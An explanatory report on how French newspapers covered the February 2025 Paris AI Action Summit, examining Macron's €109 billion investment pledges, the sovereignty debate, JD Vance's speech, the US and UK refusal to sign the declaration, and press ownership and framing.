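# French press coverage of the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

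## The summit and the four newspapers

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. On the second day, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation in a speech, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration. Some researchers and campaigners complained that the organisers had neglected safety. Four national dailies with politically different readerships, Le Monde, Le Figaro, Les Echos and Libération, covered the summit. Some of their owners had investments in the AI industry.

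### From "safety" to "action"

The British government called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, capped attendance at 100 people from some 30 countries and limited the agenda to the dangers of advanced AI. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and its title omitted the word "safety". In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the new name marked a turn from risk management towards optimism and the adoption of AI. A member of the summit's steering committee described the same shift more favourably in *AI Action Summit*, a blog post published by Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups. The post said France had chosen to move away from the focus on safety and promote open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion.

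The organisers presented the change as a continuation. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* credits Bletchley Park with starting work on a scientific consensus about AI and gives Paris the next task, developing technical solutions and common standards. In it, the organisers called safety and security central to trust and promised to take stock of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made. Caroli's statement that safety "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents" is therefore too strong for the press kit. But safety had gone from being the subject of a summit to being part of one of five tracks. In his preface, Macron listed his concerns as the reliability of information, the protection of rights and unequal access. He did not mention loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. He called the future of AI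 a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence", meaning that France and Europe should be able to build and run AI without depending on others.

The government also wanted to ease public concern about AI at home. In a recent Ifop survey, 79 percent of French respondents had said they were concerned about it. The AFP report *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) quotes the digital minister, Clara Chappaz, as saying that the public debates around the summit were meant to show useful applications and "stoke confidence and speed up adoption". Macron's envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, promised a tone "neither catastrophising, nor naive".

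### Programme and guests

The summit proper lasted two days, but the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) sets out an "AI Action Week" of six:

- 6 and 7 February: a scientific conference on AI, science and society at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris.
- 8 and 9 February: a weekend of events on AI and culture, open to the public.
- 10 February: a forum at the Grand Palais for governments, companies, researchers, artists, journalists and civil society, followed by a dinner at the Élysée, the presidential palace.
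- 11 February: the plenary session of heads of state and government, with a business day at Station F, a Paris start-up campus, and side events elsewhere in the city.

The preparations covered five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Each theme had its own envoy and a working group that had been meeting since the summer of 2024.

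Besides Vance, the most senior politicians on the guest list were the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit, and China's vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang. The French also expected Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz. An unusually full set of chief executives came from the industry. *AI summit in Paris*, a preview from the German technology news site heise online, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025), a guide from the start-up news site Maddyness, lists demonstrations by Sundar Pichai of Google and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, the leading French developer of AI models, on the first afternoon, before Macron's speech at 5:30.

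The French press's own unions regarded AI as a subject of workplace dispute, and some journalists planned to attend a counter-summit that afternoon at the Théâtre de la Concorde. Eric Barbier, a reporter at the regional daily L'Est Républicain who handled questions of generative AI for the journalists' union SNJ, helped to organise it. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l’I.A* (2025) announced that about twenty teachers, journalists, translators, dubbing actors and others would testify to how AI was already affecting their work.

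### Stargate and DeepSeek

Two pieces of news in January 2025 set the mood for the summit. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan backed by President Donald Trump to spend $500 billion over five years on data centres in the United States. Within days DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, challenged the American companies' lead with models that performed about as well as theirs but had taken far less computing power to develop. In Le Monde of 3 February, David Larousserie and Nicolas Six noted that DeepSeek's model was still among the largest, with 671 billion parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts in training. Stargate suggested that a country without hundreds of billions to spend was out of the race, while DeepSeek gave Europeans what heise online called a "glimmer of hope" that they could catch up with less money. Macron's office saw both as reasons for urgency, and an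 official told reporters before the summit that it came at the right time as a "wake-up call" for France and Europe.

### Readers, leanings and owners

Le Monde sells the most copies of the four newspapers, print and digital combined, and is considered a newspaper of record. The linguist Bertin (2023) writes in *La lexie intelligence artificielle dans les titres de presse français* that it has a reputation for seriousness and impartiality. Readers commonly place it on the centre-left. Xavier Niel, founder of the telecoms group Iliad, was a shareholder in the newspaper in February 2025. He was also an investor in Mistral AI and a founding funder of Kyutai, a Paris research laboratory that had a demonstration slot at the summit. On 7 February, Iliad announced that it would invest €3 billion in AI, including €2.5 billion in data centres. Le Monde also had an interest of its own, having signed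 an agreement in March 2024 under which OpenAI pays to use its articles.

Le Figaro, founded in 1826, is the oldest French daily. Its readers are mostly on the right, and Bertin describes its positions as conservative, and free-market on the economy. It belongs to the Dassault family's holding company, which is also the largest shareholder in the software firm Dassault Systèmes, whose subsidiary Outscale runs cloud computing services. In its list of France's strengths in the summit press kit, the government named three private operators of powerful computing centres, including Outscale and Scaleway, which belongs to Niel's Iliad.

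Les Echos is a pro-market business daily read by managers, investors and officials. LVMH, the luxury group headed by Bernard Arnault, has owned it since 2007. LVMH's newspaper group co-founded VivaTech, an annual Paris technology fair where AI companies rent stands and seek customers, though AI is not LVMH's core business.

Libération began in 1973 as a radical paper and, in Bertin's account, became "more bourgeois" from the 1980s. It remains the main daily of the French left and is libertarian on social questions. The telecoms group Altice transferred it to a non-profit endowment fund in 2020. Of the four papers, Libération had the least visible stake in the AI business.

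These ties show that an owner or a newspaper stood to gain from the growth of AI, but not that anyone altered an article. A favourable article is weak evidence of that. Le Figaro, given its economic line, would probably cover private investment warmly under any owner. A better test would compare how papers with and without the tie covered the same event, compare one paper's coverage before and after a change of owner, or use testimony from the newsroom.

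Two small pieces of evidence from the summit count against a simple account of owners' influence. In Le Monde, Piquard's *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* (2025) named Iliad among the investors, disclosed in brackets that Niel was a shareholder of the paper, and reported warnings about the electricity that data centres would use. France Inter, a public radio station, gave Niel and Mensch its main morning interview on 10 February, which shows that industry figures can get prominent coverage without an ownership tie. Radio France's *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025), the press release for that day's schedule, also includes an hour on AI's environmental costs and a report on low-paid AI workers in Kenya. Neither case rules out subtler pressure, since published coverage does not show which stories editors decided not to commission.

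### Reports, editorials and tribunes

French newspapers cover an event like this in several kinds of article, which differ in how far they represent the paper's own position. A news report is signed by a journalist, who is accountable for its facts. An editorial states the newspaper's position, and Le Monde normally leaves its editorials unsigned. A tribune is a signed opinion piece by an outside contributor. Staff columns fall between editorials and tribunes, since columnists work for the paper but argue in their own names.

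Readers abroad can easily miss the distinction because they tend to cite all of these articles as "Le Monde" or "Le Figaro". On 10 February, for example, Le Monde published a tribune in which the economist Mariana Mazzucato urged Europe to resist "digital feudalism", her term for platforms that make their money by extracting rents from users and suppliers. The tribune came from Project Syndicate, which sells commentary to newspapers around the world. Le Monde's opinion editors thought the argument worth printing during the summit, but that does not mean the paper agreed with it.

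### What a frame is

News reports have a slant even when every fact in them is right, and media researchers usually call this slant a frame. *Framing*, by the American political scientist Entman (1993), gives the standard definition, which is that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". The selection promotes a particular answer to one or more of four questions: what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those responsible, and what to do. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned them and recommended support for the other side.

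Entman illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers emphasised the deaths instead, saying that 400 people would die under the same option, 22 percent chose it.

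According to the headline of Piquard's 9 February report, for example, Macron means to measure himself against the United States with the announcement of "€109 billion" of private investment. The headline presents France's place in a contest with America as the problem and money as the remedy. It gives no cause and little open judgement, since the verb *entend* ("means to") leaves open whether he will succeed. The newspaper puts the figure in quotation marks as Macron's claim and adds the word "private" outside them to clarify that this was not state spending.

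Further down in his article, Piquard reported that data centres were already adding tension to debate over the grid around Paris and Marseille, and that groups such as The Shift Project, a think tank on energy and climate, warned of competition with cars and industry for electricity. A headline based on that passage would have been just as accurate, and would have presented scarce electricity as the problem and restraint as a plausible remedy.

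Entman thought such omissions as important as what a text includes, and he distinguished scattering contrary facts through a story from challenging its frame. Piquard partly challenged the frame when he closed by observing that the investments gave the impression of a race for power and fit poorly with the summit's message of "frugal" AI. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it, so an analysis of headlines is evidence about newspapers and only indirectly about public opinion.

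### Counts of the coverage

The studies of French AI coverage most relevant to these newspapers predate the summit. Bertin searched the press database Europresse for headlines and standfirsts (the short summaries under a headline) containing the term "artificial intelligence" or its French abbreviation in six national dailies over the year from 20 January 2021. He found 82 examples, including 38 in Le Figaro, 24 in Le Monde and 4 in Libération. Les Echos was not in the sample. He sorted the examples by point of view into fascination with the technology, business enthusiasm, a wish to explain, and ethical concern, and concluded that enthusiasm outweighed worry. Of Le Figaro's 38 examples, 17 dealt with economics, such as funding rounds or France's place in international competition, compared with about a quarter of Le Monde's. Libération's were mostly about culture and, to his surprise, showed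 much the same fascination as the popular press.

This is a useful but limited baseline. Four headlines are too few to characterise Libération's coverage, and Bertin did his work before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject. Two other studies are wider in scope. González-Arias and López-García, in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, examine how newspapers in Belgium, France, Portugal and Spain construct the risk of AI. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) is a large-scale audit of French news headlines from 2022 to 2025, a period that includes the summit. For broadcasting, the national audiovisual archive, INA (2026), ranked the hundred words that French television and radio used most in 2025. "Artificial intelligence" is not among them, and INA's review has no separate count for the summit.

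This account of how the four newspapers covered the week of 10 February is based on individual articles. They show what a paper printed and how a given journalist or contributor judged the event, but not how much space each subject received or which view was typical of the paper.

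## 9–10 February: the €109 billion and the argument over sovereignty

Macron announced the €109 billion in an interview on the public channel France 2 on Sunday 9 February. He called the sum "exactly the equivalent for France" of what the United States had announced with Stargate, as translated in Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France*. It was also far more than France had spent on AI until then. Three days earlier, the government had counted a little over €2.5 billion invested in research and technology since 2018, in the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025).

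### What made up the total

Most of the money was for data centres to train and run AI systems. In Le Monde that Sunday, Piquard named the largest investors. On Monday, Reuters correspondent Gabriel Stargardter added several more, citing the Élysée and the companies.

| Investor | Base | Pledge (€ billion) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX and partners | United Arab Emirates and France | 30–50 | AI campus, location undecided |
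| Brookfield | Canada | 20 | Mainly a data centre at Cambrai, by 2030 |
| Bpifrance | France (public bank) | 10 | AI companies, by 2029 |
| Fluidstack | United Kingdom | 10 | First phase of a supercomputer, due in 2026 |
| Digital Realty | United States | up to 6 | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo | United States | about 4.8 | Energy for AI |
| Iliad | France | 3 | Mostly data centres |
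| Amazon | United States | 1.2 | Cloud computing |
| Equinix | United States | 0.6 | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |
| Mistral AI | France | "several billion" | Data centre in Essonne, south of Paris |

Without Mistral, which gave no exact figure, these pledges add up to €86 billion to €106 billion, depending on how much the Emirates invest. The official total therefore seems to be based on the upper end of the Emirati range. At the lower end, Mistral and the investors Macron mentioned without giving amounts, such as Orange and Thales, would have had to supply about €23 billion.

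Foreign companies and funds account for €73–93 billion of the list, or 67–85 percent of the €109 billion. The foreign share may be somewhat lower because French companies were to join the Emirati consortium.

It is less clear whether the total included public money. In his speech at the Grand Palais on 10 February (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025), Macron described the whole €109 billion as private investment, foreign and French. But Bpifrance is a public bank, and without its €10 billion the named pledges come to only €76–96 billion. "Private" is also a loose description of MGX, a fund backed by the Emirati state.

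Not all of the money was new or certain. Amazon had already pledged its €1.2 billion in May 2024 at Choose France, the annual event at which Macron courts foreign investors. Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent, with the government.

### The comparison with Stargate

Stargate's $500 billion was worth about €485 billion at the time, more than four times the French total. But Macron told the Grand Palais audience that the amounts were the same "if we compare France to the US, as a market", and his office compared them relative to GDP.

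The comparison with Stargate holds quite well per inhabitant. The French pledges came to about €1,600 for each of France's 68 million people, and Stargate to about €1,430 for each of 340 million Americans. As a share of 2024 GDP, the French total was about 3.7 percent and Stargate about 1.7 percent, so by his office's own measure Macron could have claimed more than double the American effort.

*Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, an issue of the French technology newsletter Cafetech, called the comparison mistaken because Stargate was a single initiative, while the French figure combined separate announcements to reach a large number. A like-for-like comparison would add up American announcements too. According to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), the American technology giants spent more than 100 billion on data centres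 and computing power in 2024, over 35 percent more than the year before. Adding five more years of spending at the 2024 rate would roughly double the American total. The French total would then be about equal to the American one as a share of GDP and little more than half of it per inhabitant. Because American spending was still growing, even this estimate probably overstates France's relative position.

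In *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive*, the French edition of the same paper, Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) estimated that €250–300 billion was needed, more than twice the €109 billion. Their minimum goal was for France to have a tenth of the AI computing capacity of the United States. At the time, all of Europe had 4 percent of the world's capacity.

### "Plug, baby, plug"

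Piquard's article of 9 February gave Macron's case for building data centres in France, then the objections to it. Macron had said on France 2 that nuclear power gave France the most carbon-free energy in Europe, so its data centres would be "clean", whereas American ones ran on oil and gas. He also said that the new sites would take nothing from households because France exported electricity.

He expanded on this the next evening, telling investors that nuclear plants supplied more than 75 percent of French electricity, that the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the previous year, and that the government had found 35 sites ready for data centres. He said that in France it was "plug, baby, plug", alluding to Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill".

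The exports Macron cited would have supplied about ten data centres drawing one gigawatt around the clock, each using about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. France therefore had power to spare over 2024 as a whole, but a national surplus that year does not rule out the problems Piquard's article warned about, which were future demand and crowded local grids. Marseille had considered a moratorium on new projects.

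Piquard questioned whether spending on this scale fitted the summit's message of "frugal" AI, though he did not dispute that French data centres would emit less carbon.

Six days earlier, Larousserie and Six had set out the technical case for frugality in Le Monde. They quoted Gaël Varoquaux, a researcher at the French computer science institute Inria, who accepted that larger models perform better but doubted that many practical tasks need them. They cited ModernBERT, a model with fewer than 500 million parameters that is very good at retrieving information from text and runs on a modest graphics card. They also mentioned the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency increases use so much that the savings disappear. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques expected something similar among developers of leading models. It estimated that the cost of training these models was growing by a factor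 of 2.4 a year, and thought DeepSeek's savings would not persuade the developers to spend less.

### Ownership, location or speed

In this debate, "sovereignty" could mean that French or European companies owned the computers and models, that the computers were in France, or that France kept pace with the United States and China. A project could meet some of these aims without meeting all of them. For example, a campus financed by an Emirati fund would be in France and might help the country keep pace, but much of it would be foreign-owned.

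Macron's speech of 10 February was mainly about pace ("We are back in the race now") and location. He touched on ownership when he urged European companies to "buy European", but immediately added that he had nothing against American or Asian products.

Piquard frames the subject as a contest with America, and the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the article. Ownership comes up twice, in Macron's remark that not all the investors were foreign and in Mistral's wish to "ensure its independence" with its own data centre.

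Le Figaro interviewed Sikander Rashid, head of Europe at the investor Brookfield. In the passage that French Tech Journal's *La Machine 17* quotes, he praised French engineers and nuclear power and called France "the most vocal country in Europe to host this infrastructure". Rashid had an obvious interest in the plan, and his comments don't show Le Figaro's own view.

In an op-ed in Le Monde on 10 February, Mazzucato argued that the question for the summit was whether Europeans could open up a different path, guided by "public value", not whether they could compete with China and the United States. She was concerned about control of the market, because even if AI cost nothing to develop, companies would still need the large cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google to deploy it. She expected AI companies to follow Facebook and Google, which she said had come to manipulate users' attention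 for profit. She wanted governments to make platforms disclose how they use their algorithms. She also pointed out that public money had paid for the internet and GPS, on which private companies then built their fortunes.

By her argument, French ownership would not be enough, because a French platform could extract rents too. The tribune is less convincing on how to build an alternative. She cited DeepSeek as proof that one is possible, but cheaper models alone do not weaken the cloud companies' control over deployment.

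In a column for Les Echos, the economist Xavier Jaravel argued for adopting AI quickly. If the economic gains come mostly from using AI, whether French companies and workers adopt it matters more than who owns the data centres. But quickly adopting American services would deepen the dependence that worries Mazzucato.

Le Monde's reporting suggests that employees were ahead of their employers in adopting AI. On 6 February Anne Rodier and Jules Thomas cited a survey by the staffing company Adecco in which 48 percent of workers used generative AI daily, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Of those who used it, 55 percent did so without permission or an agreed framework. In an earlier Adecco survey, only 34 percent of executives planned to train their staff in AI, and the others were considering hiring the skills from outside. Adoption may therefore depend more on managers, training and talks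 with unions than on more data centres.

How Le Figaro, Les Echos and Libération themselves judged the investment remains open on this evidence. Rashid and Jaravel spoke for themselves.

### Foreign money and French control

The foreign share of the pledges drew the most direct criticism. In the magazine Causeur, Cyrille Dalmont of the Thomas More Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that American actors had designed, financed and built Stargate for American interests, while the French plan depended on capital from the Emirates, Canada and elsewhere. He said France had obtained no guarantees about who would control the infrastructure, data and technology. The European Conservative's *Macron Touts Major Investments at Paris AI Summit* (2025) summarised his argument for readers abroad.

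His contrast is too simple. Piquard reported that Stargate's backers included SoftBank, which is Japanese, and MGX, the same Emirati fund that was investing in France. Foreign capital is therefore compatible with national control. The difference is that an American company, OpenAI, would use Stargate's computers for its own models, whereas many of the investors in France could rent space to anyone. Dalmont's point about guarantees still holds.

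Politicians raised the same objection in parliament during the summit. In the exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, accused Macron of begging at the Grand Palais and putting France in the hands of foreign states. He proposed a sovereign wealth fund to invest French savings, a preference for French and European companies in public purchasing, and exemptions for strategic companies from EU data protection law and the AI Act.

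The industry minister, Marc Ferracci, replied that the €109 billion would create jobs and build French sovereignty and independence. He said investors were coming for the land, fast internet connections and low-carbon electricity, and that the government was offering them ready-to-use sites. He did not say how France would control computers it did not own.

Philippe Latombe, a centrist deputy whose party supported the government, asked just after the summit how the government would protect the data in the new centres. The digital minister, Clara Chappaz, replied in an answer that appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*. She cited SecNumCloud, a French security certification for cloud services that handle sensitive data, and public support for French providers such as OVHcloud and Scaleway. Certification can keep a hospital's records with a trusted provider, but it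 does not give French developers access to the chips in an Emirati or American data centre. Latombe noted that the national health data platform still needed to move to a sovereign host.

### The pledges by late 2026

Some of the February promises soon became more concrete. At Choose France in May 2025 the government announced 53 investments worth €40.8 billion, according to the Direction générale du Trésor's *8e édition du Sommet Choose France* (2025). The law firm Freshfields counted three of them, worth €20.8 billion, as implementing commitments from the February summit. Brookfield confirmed its first site at Cambrai, and Digital Realty announced two projects for €2.3 billion, well short of the €6 billion it had mentioned in February.

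Larger pledges followed in 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*, dated 1 June, lists 71 foreign projects worth €93 billion across all sectors. SoftBank accounted for nearly half, with an initial €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts of data centres in Hauts-de-France, in northern France, by 2031. Brookfield raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion and added a second site at Escaudain. MGX and Bpifrance expected to choose a second site soon, which would cost about €7.5 billion.

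SoftBank's full plan was for five gigawatts and up to €75 billion, more than two-thirds of the total Macron had announced in February 2025. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, counted the full plan and so reported a higher figure for AI alone than the government gave for all sectors. Announcing the deal, Macron (2026) said France had guaranteed three gigawatts and was looking for more sites. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, noted that his case still relied largely on money and infrastructure he did not control.

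The argument over ownership sharpened as the projects grew. Latombe chaired a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, and the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain wrote its report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), which the National Assembly registered on 8 July. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that data centre projects had by then reserved nearly 15 gigawatts, equal to 24 percent of France's nuclear capacity. Over 90 percent of the reserved power was for non-European companies, according to *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026), an article for the environmental news site Bon Pote. In a leaflet on the inquiry, *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, Chatelain wrote that building data centres in France did not guarantee sovereignty, and proposed a moratorium on projects that failed to serve it.

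Such a moratorium would need a definition of a sovereign data centre, and Kloetzli doubted that anyone had a workable one. Politicians from the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon to Jordan Bardella of the Rassemblement National were using the word "sovereign" for opposite programmes. She also noted that the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic that summer to cut off foreigners' access to its most powerful models for a time. Data centres in France could not have prevented that, because the models belonged to an American company.

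Permits and grid connections were the main practical obstacles. In February 2025 Macron promised investors a "Notre-Dame approach", named after the cathedral's quick restoration, with simpler procedures and one person in charge. The state can now speed up a data centre project by declaring it of major national interest. The École de guerre économique (2026), a Paris business school, warned that this deprives local officials of bargaining power, and recommended binding agreements on jobs, waste heat and disclosure of consumption. Chang reported that officials and investors were still warning in June 2026 that approvals and grid limits could delay the new projects.

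Part of the shortage on the grid comes from capacity that data centres reserve but do not use. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) cites figures from RTE, which runs the high-voltage network, on eight data centres connected since 2016. They had contracts for 800 megawatts and used 120. If all the projects on the 2026 list drew their full 15 gigawatts, they would need about 130 terawatt-hours a year, well above the exports Macron had boasted of. At the rate of use RTE observed, they would need about 20 terawatt-hours, but the unused reservations would still keep other customers waiting for a connection.

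## 11 February: Vance's speech and the unsigned declaration

Vance addressed the plenary session at the Grand Palais two days after Macron presented the €109 billion as France's answer to Stargate. It was Vance's first trip abroad as vice-president, and Macron and Modi were in the audience. It was confirmed soon afterwards that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom would sign the summit's declaration.

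### The speech

Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about "AI safety", which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" at Bletchley Park (GZERO Media, 2025). The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), identified four priorities in the speech. Vance wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard", governments to avoid excessive regulation, developers to keep ideological bias out of AI, and workers to benefit from its growth. On the first point, he promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and made there. Other countries, as America's partners, could use these systems.

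Vance's attack on regulation drew the most attention. Too much of it, he said, "could kill a transformative industry", and he asked Europeans to look at AI "with optimism rather than trepidation". He named two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, covered his remarks on the Digital Services Act. He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online but not that they should keep adults from opinions they consider misinformation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported his claim that smaller technology companies were leaving European markets because of the GDPR's compliance costs and the risk of fines.

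Accounts differ on whether he also attacked the AI Act. GZERO Media included it among the laws he called onerous, while IAPP said that he never mentioned it. IAPP's version fits the quoted passages better, because they all concern online content or personal data. Vance's specific complaints were therefore about laws that already bound American platforms, and he said much less about how Europe should regulate AI models.

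In the last part of the speech, Vance warned about China without naming it. He cited exports of surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said that working with authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seize its information infrastructure. The Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away. (The guest list had named another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang.) On Monday Macron had said that he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China. At the official dinner at the Élysée that evening, Vance had left just before Zhang spoke, according to an analysis on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes foreign journalism in English. The timing suggests a snub, though the analysis includes no explanation from Vance.

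Vance's argument about infrastructure was close to that of French advocates of sovereignty, except that they also applied it to American companies. He closed his warning with the Silicon Valley adage that if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product. Mazzucato had made much the same complaint about Facebook and Google the day before.

### The text of the declaration

The official French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has six numbered points and covers only civilian uses of AI. A separate statement covered military uses, and only 26 countries supported it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the online course provider DeepLearning.AI.

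The signatories set six priorities. They wanted to widen access to AI, make it trustworthy, encourage innovation without letting a few firms dominate the market, improve its effects on work, make it sustainable, and coordinate its governance internationally. Three initiatives gave these aims some substance:

- A platform and incubator for public interest AI, which nine countries founded: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.
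- An observatory of AI's effects on energy, within the International Energy Agency.
- A network of observatories to study and anticipate its effects on jobs, training and education.

In most of the rest of the declaration, the signatories recognised needs, noted existing efforts and looked forward to future meetings. On employment, they endorsed "social dialogue", the French term for talks between employers and unions. Rodier and Thomas reported in Le Monde on 6 February that French unions wanted to go further, with a national agreement across all industries, as the government's own AI commission had recommended in March 2024. Works councils often had to threaten employers with prosecution for obstruction before managers would discuss AI at all.

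The declaration lists "safe" and "secure" among the qualities AI should have, along with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Point 5 covers trust and safety in three sentences. The signatories wrote that both must advance if economies are to benefit from AI. They credited the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits with strengthening cooperation on safety, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to make AI more transparent.

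The organisers had promised a review of those commitments, but the declaration does not include one or identify which companies had kept them. It also does not mention loss of control, the use of AI in cyberattacks, or the International AI Safety Report, which had appeared thirteen days earlier. Safety advocates considered these omissions serious.

The declaration also contains no call for new laws. It refers only to governance, standards and respect for national and international "frameworks", although Free Malaysia Today's *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025) described it as a call to surround the technology with regulation. China and the European Union, whose AI laws have little in common, could both sign the declaration without changing those laws.

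### Who signed, and why two countries did not

The Élysée's list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61. A late signature may explain the difference, since the Élysée had said more countries might sign in the following hours. The list includes all 27 EU members, China, India, Japan, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and the United Kingdom are the only G7 countries missing from it.

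Washington gave no immediate reason for not signing. Worldcrunch's analysis attributed the refusal to the declaration's vocabulary, which was foreign to the Trump administration, and even more to the outlook behind it. This is an inference, but the text supports it. The declaration contained little that a government opposed only to regulation would have refused, but almost every point touched on "inclusive" or "sustainable" AI, gender equality, linguistic diversity or a dialogue through the United Nations.

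Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, Keir Starmer's spokesperson first said that the country would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. A government spokesman then said that the government "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration", as City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported, but found that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Asked whether Britain was following the United States, Starmer's spokesperson said that they did not know the American position. Britain had also joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity.

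The complaint about clarity is fair, because the signatories committed to very little. The one about national security is harder to assess. The declaration was limited to civilian uses, as was the practice at earlier summits, including Britain's own, so the British can hardly have expected a section on weapons. But civilian models can also help people carry out attacks, and the declaration does not address that. These objections may not fully explain Britain's refusal to sign. A wish not to side with Europe against a new American administration would also have led Britain to refuse, and no British official would have admitted to that motive.

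### French failure or American break

The refusals could be presented as a failure of French diplomacy or as an American break with multilateralism, the practice of settling common problems through negotiation among many states. The Worldcrunch analysis took the second view. Diplomats normally negotiate such texts for weeks, leaving leaders only a few disputed passages to resolve, but the Americans rejected the whole document. The analysis linked this to Trump's withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French foreign policy institute Ifri, in an interview with RFI's Coffey, also called the refusal a sign of the difficulties facing multilateralism. Worldcrunch does not name the French outlet that first published its analysis, so the piece is not evidence of the position of any of the four newspapers.

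This explanation is convincing for the United States, because only a very different text would have won Vance's signature, and that text might have lost others. It does not explain the refusal of the United Kingdom, which was not leaving international institutions and said that it agreed with much of the text. According to the analysis, nobody seemed to know why London had refused, although the fact-checking charity Full Fact was already responding to the government's reasons on 11 February, in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). If the hosts failed anywhere, it was in losing a close partner over wording that more work might have fixed. Heise online reported that France played down the declaration's importance after the refusals.

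### Macron's call to simplify

On regulation, the hosts and Vance were closer than his speech suggested. Macron had called for Europe to "go faster" and promised, "We will simplify." IAPP took this as a sign that he was open to reconsidering European rules. Von der Leyen promised at the summit to cut red tape, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Semafor observed in *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) that Europe appeared to be having second thoughts about its rules. The summit's conversations had some of the "deregulatory flavor" Vance had hoped to hear.

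They did not all mean the same thing, however. Part of Macron's simplification concerned building permits and grid connections for data centres, on which Vance had no reason to comment. Vance mainly targeted rules on content and personal data, which Macron was not offering to abandon. Macron also wanted Europe to take a "third way" between the United States and China, with rules that would make people trust AI, while Vance wanted fewer rules so that American products could spread. A newspaper could therefore welcome lighter regulation and still reject Vance's speech.

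### Regulation in the four newspapers

The papers may therefore not have divided simply, with Les Echos and Le Figaro welcoming deregulation and Libération opposing it. A free-market paper might agree with Vance on red tape but resent his promise of American dominance, especially if its readers run companies that compete with American ones. A left-wing paper might defend the Digital Services Act against him and criticise Macron for making concessions. It remains unclear how the four newspapers judged the speech and the refusals between 11 and 13 February, or how they treated the British decision and Macron's promise to simplify.

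Even within Le Monde, articles from the days before took different approaches to the subject. On 3 February, Larousserie and Six wrote that the officials and companies meeting in Paris would have to continue developing regulation. They mentioned this in passing, after describing the International AI Safety Report, as if it were plainly the summit's purpose. Six days later, Piquard's report on the €109 billion focused on Macron, and rules on AI played no part in it.

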